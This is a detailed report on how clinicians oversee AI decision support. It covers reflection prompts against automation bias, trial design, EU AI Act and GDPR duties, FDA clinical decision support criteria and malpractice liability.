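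Medical educators studied ways to make doctors reflect long before language models existed. Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues developed a procedure called deliberate reflection. A doctor writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that contradict it, and those that should be present but are not. The doctor does the same for other possible diagnoses and ranks them all. In an experiment they published in 2008, the procedure improved residents' diagnoses of complex cases but did not affect their diagnoses of simple ones.

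A 2016 review by Lambe and colleagues found that guided reflection was the most consistently successful technique it covered, though most of the studies involved early-career doctors. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which checklists, diagnostic time-outs and other prompts at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

Wrong advice from a machine resembles a distraction that researchers have studied. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* draws on five experiments with 265 residents. In one, some cases contained a "salient distracting feature", a detail that strongly suggests a diagnosis but is irrelevant. Residents diagnosed these cases significantly worse. A doctor who reflects may notice that the rest of the case does not fit the detail, and the same check could expose a wrong recommendation. The machine that Haselager and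 colleagues propose for back pain would ask doctors much the same questions that they ask themselves in deliberate reflection.

There is little direct evidence that the benefit carries over to advice from a machine, and some reason to expect a smaller one. Unlike a distracting detail, a recommendation from a system that is 96% accurate is good evidence, so a doctor who finds a mismatch may reasonably suspect their own reasoning rather than the recommendation. Deliberate reflection also takes time. If it mainly helps with complex cases, clinicians would waste much of that time on routine recommendations unless they could tell in advance which cases needed it.

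### Experiments outside medicine in 2026

The newest experiments on making people think mostly involve writing with a language model, so they are only indirect evidence about clinicians. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plan for a writing task before they judged its draft. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Questions about what would happen if a step changed were less effective, and combining both kinds was no better and may have been worse.

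Participants still found the "what if" questions more helpful. Hospitals that choose a design by asking clinicians which they prefer, as in the interviews with six spine specialists, could therefore pick the less effective one.

*Who Thinks First?* separates the effect of thinking from the effect of waiting, which Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second delay could not do. Its 398 participants wrote an essay under one of four conditions. In one, the AI would not write text for them until they had stated a position and given at least one argument for it. In another, they waited as long as someone in the first condition had, regardless of what they had written themselves. All participants then looked for errors in eight AI-written passages without AI help.

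Participants who had to make an argument finished the error check faster than those who only had to wait. The two groups were about equally accurate at telling flawed passages from sound ones, but those who made an argument were better at identifying the type of error. Total time did not differ significantly among the four conditions. Engaging early therefore seems to have reduced later effort without helping people find more errors.

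In a third experiment, reported in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 office workers wrote two briefs with AI. For the first brief, half used controls that prompted them to specify their goals and divide up the task. They wrote better first briefs than the others and kept an advantage on the second, when nobody had the controls. They also found the AI less helpful and more mentally demanding. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a comparable gain in people's own skill from explanations that contrast the AI's reasoning with a person's likely answer.

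A hospital worried about deskilling would want lasting effects like these. But both briefs in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment were part of the same session, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of using such prompts for months.

The wider evidence is mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that objectively measured whether people relied on AI when they should. The intervention had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so even a clear result would need testing on experts.

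### What a trial of a reflection machine would have to measure

A decisive trial would give three groups of clinicians the same decision support system. One group would also use a reflection machine, another would get a generic question, such as "Are you sure?", after each decision, and the third would get neither. If the generic question helped as much as the reflection machine, the benefit would come from the pause, and the hospital would not need the more complex software.

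The trial would have to count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) shows one way to do this outside medicine. Participants answered ten questions from an American law school admission test with advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. The researchers compared how often participants agreed with correct advice and how often they recovered from incorrect advice.

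Both numbers matter because correct advice is much more common in a hospital. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reflection machine that raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 70% would help clinicians catch four more. If it also led them to reject one more correct recommendation in every hundred, it would cause about ten new errors. This might still be worthwhile if the new errors were unnecessary scans and the prevented ones were missed cancers, so the researchers would also need to record how much harm each error could do.

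The trial would also have to be large because errors are rare. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60% would require nearly 400 wrong recommendations in each group. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, each group would need more than 19,000 recommendations, or 25 clinicians receiving 40 a day for about four weeks. The number needed would be higher still because decisions by the same clinician tend to be similar. Researchers could not ethically plant errors in the care of real patients, so they would have to use old cases or let the system make its own mistakes and identify them later.

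Time is easier to measure, but the researchers should count the time taken by the many questions that change nothing and by any extra tests the questions prompt. A question that takes ten seconds to read could lead to an hour in a scanner. That hour would be worthwhile for the man with spinal stenosis, but less so for a patient whose diagnosis was already right.

Four weeks would not be long enough to learn whether clinicians get used to the questions. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour over repeated use. They define three effects that a longer trial could separate:

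- **Immediate effect:** the difference the tool makes to somebody using it for the first time.
- **Habituation effect:** the difference between somebody who has used the tool all along and somebody who has just started.
- **Skilling effect:** the difference between somebody who has just lost the tool and somebody who never had it.

The first two add up to the overall effect of having the tool throughout. For example, suppose a reflection machine initially raises the catch rate by 20 percentage points, but clinicians who have used it for six months have a catch rate 15 points lower than new users. The benefit at six months would be 5 points, a quarter of what a one-day experiment would have shown. A positive skilling effect would mean clinicians had learned to question themselves, while a negative one would suggest they had come to depend on the prompts.

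To measure all three effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving the tool to some clinicians throughout the trial, never giving it to others, and having the rest start or stop using it at different times. They warn against randomly switching it on or off for each patient. A surgeon who has answered the tool's question about a missing scan may consider the same question for the next patient, even with the tool off. Both groups of patients would then benefit, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

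Greengrass also recommends periodically switching off the AI to test whether clinicians can still reason well without it. He warns that clinicians may hide their doubts if they think their employer could use a record of their reasoning to judge them. A trial of a reflection machine would record every time a clinician changed their mind, so the hospital would have to promise beforehand not to use those records in appraisals.

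## What does European law require?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will require the makers of most AI-based medical decision support systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Hospitals will have to assign this oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. For medical devices, these duties start on August 2, 2028. The Act does not set a test for whether the overseers catch errors.

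Two older laws already apply. The Medical Device Regulation governs the software's safety, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement.

### When decision support counts as high-risk

The Act reserves its oversight duties for "high-risk" AI. Medical software usually becomes high-risk through Article 6(1), which sets two conditions:

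1. The AI system is a product under one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market.

The Medical Device Regulation, which is on the list, treats software as a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Software that provides information for these decisions falls into class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. For all these classes, the manufacturer needs an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

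An image classifier that labels moles in photographs as malignant or benign is therefore high-risk, but an AI tool that schedules appointments is not. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, place scheduling tools in the minimal-risk category, which carries no specific legal requirements.

Other common tools are harder to classify. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A drug alert that follows a few IF-THEN rules written by people probably falls outside this definition, though it may still be a medical device. A more elaborate set of rules could fall within it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and lists expert systems among the types of AI that notified bodies may assess.

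Whether software is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's intended purpose, so a general-purpose language model does not become one just because a doctor asks it for a diagnosis. But a hospital that adopts such a model as its diagnostic tool could become the "provider" under Article 25 of the EU AI Act and take on the duties of a manufacturer.

The Omnibus also clarified that AI used solely for convenience or efficiency in a larger device, such as a ventilator, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone's health.

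### What the provider must build in

The Act divides the work of oversight between the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In medicine the deployer is usually a hospital or clinic.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it "effectively" while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The safeguards must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the software, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both.

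The article then lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The mole classifier examples in the right-hand column do not come from the Act.

| Point | The overseer must be able to | What the provider might supply |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance | A warning that accuracy is lower on dark skin, and a running comparison of verdicts with biopsy results |
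| (b) | Remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the output | A prompt before the doctor accepts "benign" |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | A note on what a "12% risk" means and which patients it is based on |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A "disagree" button that changes the referral |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | An off switch that leaves the photographs available to the doctor |

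Point (d) would be hard to reconcile with the earlier example, in which the pharmacist's "disagree" button only sent a comment to a committee. Point (a) is more demanding than it looks, because one clinician sees too few errors to notice a system getting worse. To make useful monitoring possible, a provider would probably have to supply figures that combine many clinicians' results.

All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider has some room to argue about how much each one requires. The Act is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. It requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control, but has no such requirement for a cancer diagnosis.

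The provider must also make the system transparent enough for the hospital to understand and use its output, and supply clear instructions, according to the European Commission's *Article 13*. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the oversight measures under Article 14. The eye-scan system described earlier did badly on images from one make of scanner, and a hospital that bought it should have been able to read about that weakness before using it on patients.

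As part of its ordinary assessment of a medical device, the notified body will check whether the device meets these requirements. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a statement from the European association of notified bodies, confirms that the Act provides for a single integrated procedure.

### What the hospital must do

Under Article 26, the hospital must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". According to Dennstädt and colleagues, the hospital must also monitor the system, keep its logs, report serious incidents, and make sure that any input data it controls are representative. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before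 using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Effective oversight also needs time and a motive to intervene, and Article 26 mentions neither. A court could read "necessary support" to include time, but a hospital could equally offer a helpdesk and leave each radiologist 20 seconds per scan. The article also preserves the hospital's freedom to organise its own resources, and it does not protect doctors who override the system from being questioned about delays in their clinics.

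A related duty already applies to hospitals. Since February 2025, Article 4 has required providers and deployers to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge staff need to use AI sensibly. The Omnibus softened this duty, so hospitals must now take measures to support staff in developing AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Dennstädt and colleagues cite a study for the European Commission in which only 26% of the hospital representatives surveyed felt prepared for their obligations under the Act. The survey came before the postponement, so hospitals now have longer to prepare than respondents expected.

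### Awareness without a test

Point (b) of Article 14, which mentions automation bias, is the only place where the Act names a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first provision of EU law to do so explicitly. They found little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose only automation bias. The Act does not mention algorithm aversion, for example, which is people's tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

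The wording is also weak, because the provider only has to enable overseers to *remain aware* of a *possible* tendency. A provider could claim to have done this with a paragraph in the manual, and Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a simple notice. Awareness also does not guarantee that overseers will catch errors. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a course on checking a language model's output, but they still did much worse when its advice contained errors.

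Laux and Ruschemeier identify two further problems. The first is that the duty falls only on the provider. Automation bias depends partly on the design of the screen, which the provider controls, but also on workload, training and accountability, which the hospital controls. Article 26 does not mention the bias. They argue that hospitals should still have to address it as far as they control its causes, because "competence" and "training" in Article 26 only make sense when read together with Article 14. This reading is plausible, but courts do not have to accept it.

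The second problem is proving that automation bias caused an error. Suppose a doctor accepts the system's verdict of "benign" and the mole turns out to be a melanoma. The doctor might have made the same mistake alone, so one case is rarely enough to prove bias. Researchers establish bias by comparing many decisions, but repeating a hospital's work as an experiment afterwards would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses instead. An expert could look at what the doctor had been told about the bias, or at time stamps showing that the doctor approved 60 images in four minutes.

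It can also be unclear what the right decision would have been. A biopsy usually shows whether a mole is cancerous, but no test can show how a back-pain patient would have done with the other treatment.

Laux and Ruschemeier still think the Act requires more than a notice. Article 14 begins by requiring that people can oversee the system *effectively*, and they argue that this makes effectiveness the legal standard for everything that follows. If overseers keep accepting wrong output, that could be evidence that the provider failed to meet the standard. The difference between the two readings matters because a company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

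There is a good case for leaving the wording flexible, and Laux and Ruschemeier make much of it themselves. The Act covers recruitment and border control as well as medicine, and a safeguard that works in one setting may fail in another. Psychologists are still unsure what causes automation bias in work with AI and what reduces it. A strict rule against overreliance could also push providers to design systems that make users reject too much advice, which would harm patients when the advice was correct.

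A fixed pass mark would also have problems. Clinicians catch obvious errors far more often than subtle ones, so a provider that had to show clinicians catching, say, 80% of errors could test them on obvious ones.

These are strong arguments against prescribing a particular safeguard or catch rate, but not against measuring how often users catch errors. The Act could have required providers to test their systems with typical users, including on cases where the system is wrong, and to publish the results. Hospitals could then compare products, and providers could choose how to improve their results. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies will want to impose the cost. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of known causes and remedies that psychologists have verified.

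The Medical Device Regulation fills part of the gap by requiring manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in using a device, including those caused by its ergonomic design and the environment where people use it. The regulation does not mention automation bias, though a notified body could reasonably ask whether a screen makes wrong advice too easy to accept.

### Would a reflection machine help a provider comply?

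Haselager and colleagues proposed their reflection machine for back pain in 2023, before the Act was final, and relied on the Commission's draft from April 2021. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the draft already contained the reference to automation bias, so this part of the argument also applies to the adopted law.

A reflection machine fits point (b) well. It reminds clinicians of their own fallibility while they are making a decision, whereas they may read a manual months earlier or not at all. Some questions could also help with points (a) and (c). For instance, the Nijmegen prototype that asks when an earlier operation took place also shows that the system lowers the predicted effect of surgery for any patient who has had one. But a provider would still need to supply a working override and a way to stop the system.

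It is much less certain that the machine would satisfy the requirement of *effective* oversight. Nobody has shown that it reduces errors, and a generic "Are you sure?" might satisfy a narrow reading of point (b) just as well. A badly designed machine could even work against the Act. The correctness module in the 2022 prototype questions clinicians only when they disagree with the system, so on its own it would encourage the tendency that point (b) addresses.

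A system that prompts clinicians to reflect might also need oversight. If it uses a patient's data to generate a question about why the patient has no fever, it arguably provides information for a diagnosis, so the Medical Device Regulation could apply to it. A provider that built it into the decision support system would then have to include it in the same assessment. A hospital that added one from another company would have to check that it was compatible with the original system's instructions.

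The machine seems a reasonable safeguard for a provider to include, but a poor one to rely on alone. A test comparing how many errors clinicians catch with and without it would be stronger evidence of compliance.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, with a later date for products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council postponed them through the Digital Omnibus, which has been in force since July 27, 2026.

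| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | AI literacy duty (softened in July 2026) |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where device law can replace parts of the Act |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for products under Annex I, including medical devices |
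| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Annex III lists emergency triage as a high-risk use, and triage software may also be a medical device. The Omnibus requires software that falls into both categories to undergo the assessment in device law, but it does not expressly state which of the two dates applies. A cautious provider would prepare for the earlier one.

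Many systems may be exempt from the duties for years. The Act will apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. If a company lawfully sells one copy of its mole classifier in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. The exemption also covers the hospitals that use it. The 2030 deadline ends the exemption for public authorities, so it could matter whether a public hospital counts as one.

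Medical devices remain in Section A of the Act's Annex I, although they were nearly moved to Section B. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A. Most of the Act does not apply to products under Section B, so lawmakers have to write similar requirements into the rules for each industry. In December 2025, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to both device law and Annex I. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that the Commission wanted to move medical devices to Section B, but Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 to leave them in Section A. The Omnibus moved only machinery.

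Under the Omnibus, the Commission can limit specific requirements for providers, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where device law already gives equal or better protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. It cannot use this power to limit the hospital's duties under Article 26.

The wider revision of device law is still under negotiation, and Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, calls the revision the "critical vehicle" for concerns the Omnibus left unresolved, so the industry will presumably try again to have devices moved to Section B. If that happened before August 2028, Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply to devices directly. The Commission would have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when writing detailed device rules. This might preserve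 most of Article 14, but the hospital's duties could disappear because device law mainly covers manufacturers.

Harmonised standards will probably decide what Article 14 means in practice. European standards bodies write these technical documents at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. No standard on awareness of automation bias had appeared when Laux and Ruschemeier wrote their paper. They want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the requirement develops with the evidence. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council still gave delays to the standards as a main reason for the postponement. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request further standards that would help companies comply with the Act and with product laws together.

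### When a clinician merely approves a score

The GDPR addresses the more basic question of whether a person made the decision at all. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, so it can apply to a score from a simple formula that may not count as AI under the Act. The Nijmegen tool for back pain could be an example.

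Since a December 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, it is less certain that a doctor's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and sold the scores to banks. The banks made the final decisions, but the Court treated the score itself as an automated decision because the banks' decisions depended so heavily on it. A low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

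van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right...*, applies the ruling to medicine. A diagnosis of skin cancer clearly affects a patient significantly, and the Court's broad idea of a "decision" could include a piece of software's verdict. The difficult word is "solely". European data protection authorities hold that a person's involvement must be meaningful, which requires someone with the competence and authority to change the outcome. van Kolfschooten concludes that this has to be judged case by case, and that automation bias gives a reason to doubt some clinicians' involvement.

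Whether Article 22 applies to the back-pain clinic probably depends on how its staff use the score. If the surgeon sees a 28% chance of success from surgery, examines the patient, discusses his answers and sends him to the rehabilitation programme, the decision probably falls outside Article 22. This is so even though the surgeon also missed the stenosis, because a decision can be meaningful without being correct. If an assistant instead sends everyone with a score below 30% to the programme and signs the form, the clinic looks much like the banks in the SCHUFA case, even if the assistant is free to decide otherwise.

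A court that looked only at how often doctors followed the score could mistake good oversight for automation, because careful doctors also agree with an accurate system almost every time. A hospital would be in a stronger position if it could show what its clinicians checked, for instance with short notes on each case.

There is also reason to be careful about applying the ruling to hospitals. In the credit case, one company produced the score and another made the decision, so a narrow reading of the law would have left people with few rights against the company that had in effect decided. A hospital usually answers for both the software it uses and its doctors' decisions, so that gap is less of a concern.

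Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can still be automated under Article 22 even if the provider and hospital have met all their duties under the AI Act and the clinician knows about automation bias. The Act concerns how providers and hospitals design and organise oversight, whereas the test in the ruling is what actually determined the outcome.

If Article 22 does apply, the hospital needs a legal basis for the automated decision. Because the decision uses health data, this generally means the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Van Kolfschooten doubts that consent protects patients well, since those who want treatment may have no real alternative. If the decision rests on consent, the patient can also demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. These rights could be important because the AI Act's right to an explanation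 does not extend to medical devices.

A patient who uses the right to human intervention gains little unless the clinician who reviews the decision looks at the evidence again. That clinician may see the same score on the same screen and have no more time than the first clinician had.

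## What do American and British rules expect of the clinician?

American law has no general duty of human oversight like the one in the EU AI Act. It exempts some decision support systems from device regulation if clinicians can check the reasons behind the recommendations, and the state medical boards' joint policy holds physicians responsible for the consequences of using them. In Britain, clinicians who use AI are still responsible for their care under ordinary negligence law. In October 2026 the British government accepted proposals to share more of the responsibility with manufacturers and hospitals, but it has not yet put them into practice.

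### Four criteria for escaping device regulation

In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts, Congress exempted some of this software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

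1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements of the body.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
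4. Its purpose is to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

The first criterion rules out software that analyses photographs, such as a mole classifier, and can also rule out software that uses only numbers. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a single blood glucose result is medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor is a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device.

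The fourth criterion is the closest American law comes to describing what a clinician's check should involve. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling the clinician what the software is for, which data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and which patients the data came from. It also recommends that the output include relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected data.

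None of this requires the clinician to follow the calculation. The FDA expressly allows for machine learning and asks for a plain-language account, however complex or secret the software is. A model that nobody can trace step by step might therefore still qualify, but its developer would have to disclose a good deal. In one FDA example, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails the fourth criterion because doctors cannot see which data it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on separate cases, or which variables counted most.

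The criterion matters because exempt software can reach patients without FDA review. Under the law, the clinician's ability to check the software in effect replaces the agency's check. If the clinician doesn't check it, the software may not have been reviewed by anyone independent of the developer.

### A drug alert and a sepsis alarm

A program that warns about drug interactions easily meets the criteria. It compares the patient's medicines and allergies with published information, and a warning may be based on one sentence in a drug's official labelling. The FDA wants such software to link directly to a trusted, current source. The simulated alerts in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment had such a link, so a doctor who doubted a warning could have checked it in a minute.

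An opaque sepsis predictor is a device. The FDA's examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. Such software fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is urgent. If it also analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings, it fails the first too.

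Making the predictor transparent would not change this. Even an alarm based on a formula that a nurse could work out on paper would be a device, since the nurse is unlikely to have time to review it before acting. Hospitals can still use a device, but its developer has to satisfy the FDA's device requirements. The FDA can authorise a model that doctors don't understand if the evidence for it is good enough.

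This seems right for sepsis, because reviewing an alert cannot reveal the cases a model misses. A developer or regulator can look for those cases before the software reaches a ward. A clear list of inputs would still have been useful with the Epic Sepsis Model, because an analyst might have noticed that it relied on doctors already suspecting sepsis.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA first issued final guidance on the four criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chair of the Senate health committee, thought the guidance added conditions not in the statute. The FDA published a revision on January 6, 2026, and a corrected version on January 29.

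| | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Discussed under the third criterion, as a reason for caution about single answers and urgent decisions | Discussed under the fourth criterion, as a reason for caution about automation and urgent decisions |
| Urgent decisions | Software for them fails the third criterion | Software for them fails the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis |
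| Single recommendation | Fails the third criterion, so the software has to offer options | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |

The change on urgent decisions mostly affects the reasoning, since a sepsis alarm is a device under either version. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the January 6 version still mentioned urgency under the third criterion in at least one place, perhaps by mistake. The FDA removed the wording on January 29, but several of its examples still cite both criteria for software that supports urgent decisions.

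The new approach to single recommendations makes more difference, and Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* describes it as one of the more important changes. For example, a program can now name one antibiotic, or estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, without the FDA enforcing device rules. A program that predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours is still a device that the FDA intends to regulate.

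In 2022 the FDA warned that people are more likely to over-rely on software that gives one answer than on software that gives a list. The 2026 guidance omits this warning. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, radiologists followed GPT-4's first diagnosis, when it was wrong, far more often if it came at the top of a list of five than if it appeared alone. Requiring a list was therefore a doubtful safeguard, and dropping the requirement may do little harm.

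The harder problem is deciding when only one option is appropriate. The National Law Review analysis points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge this. The difficulty appears in one of the agency's own examples, in which software assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as nonsurgical treatment or referral to a spine surgeon, for a professional to review.

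This is close to the decision that the Nijmegen tool supports. That decision is usually uncertain, so it is hard to see how a developer could establish in advance that only one pathway is right. If software of this kind had recommended a rehabilitation programme for the man with spinal stenosis, the surgeon reviewing the recommendation might have been the only independent check on it.

### Does being able to check mean checking?

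The fourth criterion concerns what the software is for, and the FDA does not ask developers to show that clinicians review anything. The FDA says developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases, but it sets no minimum number of errors that test users should catch.

Legal scholars Evans and Ossorio doubted the criterion early on. In *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018), they asked whether Congress had set a workable standard and whether software could give explanations a doctor would understand. Later experiments, such as the Pakistani trial described earlier, suggest that understanding is only part of the problem, because clinicians can miss errors in advice even when they have the means to check it.

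Checking a language model's answer can take a long time, according to Ashoo, because it involves three steps. The doctor has to confirm that the sources exist and contain what the model attributes to them, then that the model interpreted them correctly, and finally that its conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. The last step is the slowest, and an answer can fail it even if every citation is accurate. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models, in which rates of evidence support were only 60% to 65%.

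The same problem arises with one of the FDA's examples of software that meets the fourth criterion. The program ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies, and gives the oncologist the full reports and short summaries. The FDA assumes that the oncologist has enough time and training to assess them. If a ranking is based on ten studies and each takes 15 minutes to read, reading them all would take two and a half hours for one patient. Most oncologists would presumably read the summaries instead, which is sensible but means relying on the developer's account of the evidence.

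The drug alert is different because the clinician has only one fact to check. The fourth criterion therefore works best for software whose recommendations are quick to verify. For more complicated software, the FDA could ask developers to plant errors in a usability test and report how many the clinicians caught. This would directly test whether clinicians can review a recommendation using the information on the screen, and would be much cheaper than a clinical trial.

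### Duties on hospitals, record companies and insurers

Other American rules cover gaps in device law. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. Since May 1, 2025, a rule under that section has required them to make reasonable efforts to identify "patient care decision support tools" that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. The duty covers paper flowcharts as well as AI. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left this duty in place.

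The algorithm that used healthcare costs to estimate risk disadvantaged Black patients, even though race was not one of its inputs. The duty to look for inputs such as race would therefore not have exposed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but a hospital would have to compare the tool's results for different groups to find the problem.

A separate federal rule gives hospitals some of the information they need. Since January 2025, companies that sell certified electronic health records have had to show users 31 facts about each predictive model they supply, including what data it was trained on, how well it performed on outside data and how they assessed its fairness. In December 2025 the health department proposed abolishing this requirement as part of a deregulation programme. A hospital that depends on this information would be wise to require it in its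 contracts.

Some US states directly require a clinician's judgement. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do so, and they must consider the patient's history and circumstances. Since September 2025, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients about its use.

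Neither law sets a minimum time for the review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account. If it was accurate, licensed doctors made every decision but had too little time to read the patients' histories. California's requirement to consider individual circumstances gives a patient grounds to challenge such a denial, if the patient can find out how the doctor made it.

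### Who answers for an error?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline American physicians. Its April 2024 policy, which Ashoo quotes, calls the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI" and accountable for any harm. The federation acknowledged that physicians may be unable to explain exactly how a complex system arrived at its output, but they still have to interpret the output and justify what they do with it.

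In a malpractice case, a court decides whether the physician met the standard of care. Few such cases about AI have reached a jury, so researchers have used mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story in which a physician chose a drug dose with advice from an AI system and the patient came to harm. The system recommended either standard or unusual care, and the physician either followed or rejected the advice.

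When the advice was standard, participants judged physicians who followed it more favourably than those who rejected it. But when the advice was unusual, physicians who rejected it and gave standard care had no similar advantage. The jurors seem to have treated the AI's recommendation as some evidence of what a reasonable physician might do.

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer penalty for disagreeing with the AI. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. 56% sided with the patient when no AI was used, 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed, and 50% when the AI had missed it too. Results were similar for a missed lung cancer.

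These participants read short descriptions online, without lawyers, expert witnesses or a jury room, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and it matters for oversight. Suppose a radiologist receives 100 flags, of which 90 are false, and correctly overrides 89 of the false ones but also overrides one true flag. A jury would hear about that one mistake, but not about the 89 overrides that spared patients unnecessary tests. The safest course legally may therefore be to order the extra test every time, even if this is worse for patients as a group.

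Other professional bodies want to spread the responsibility. The American Medical Association's policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent the harm. In Britain, Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, argued similarly in 2026. According to eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors*, it thinks doctors should not automatically be liable for tools that others developed, supplied or installed, though it does not oppose AI in the health service. Both organisations speak for doctors, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

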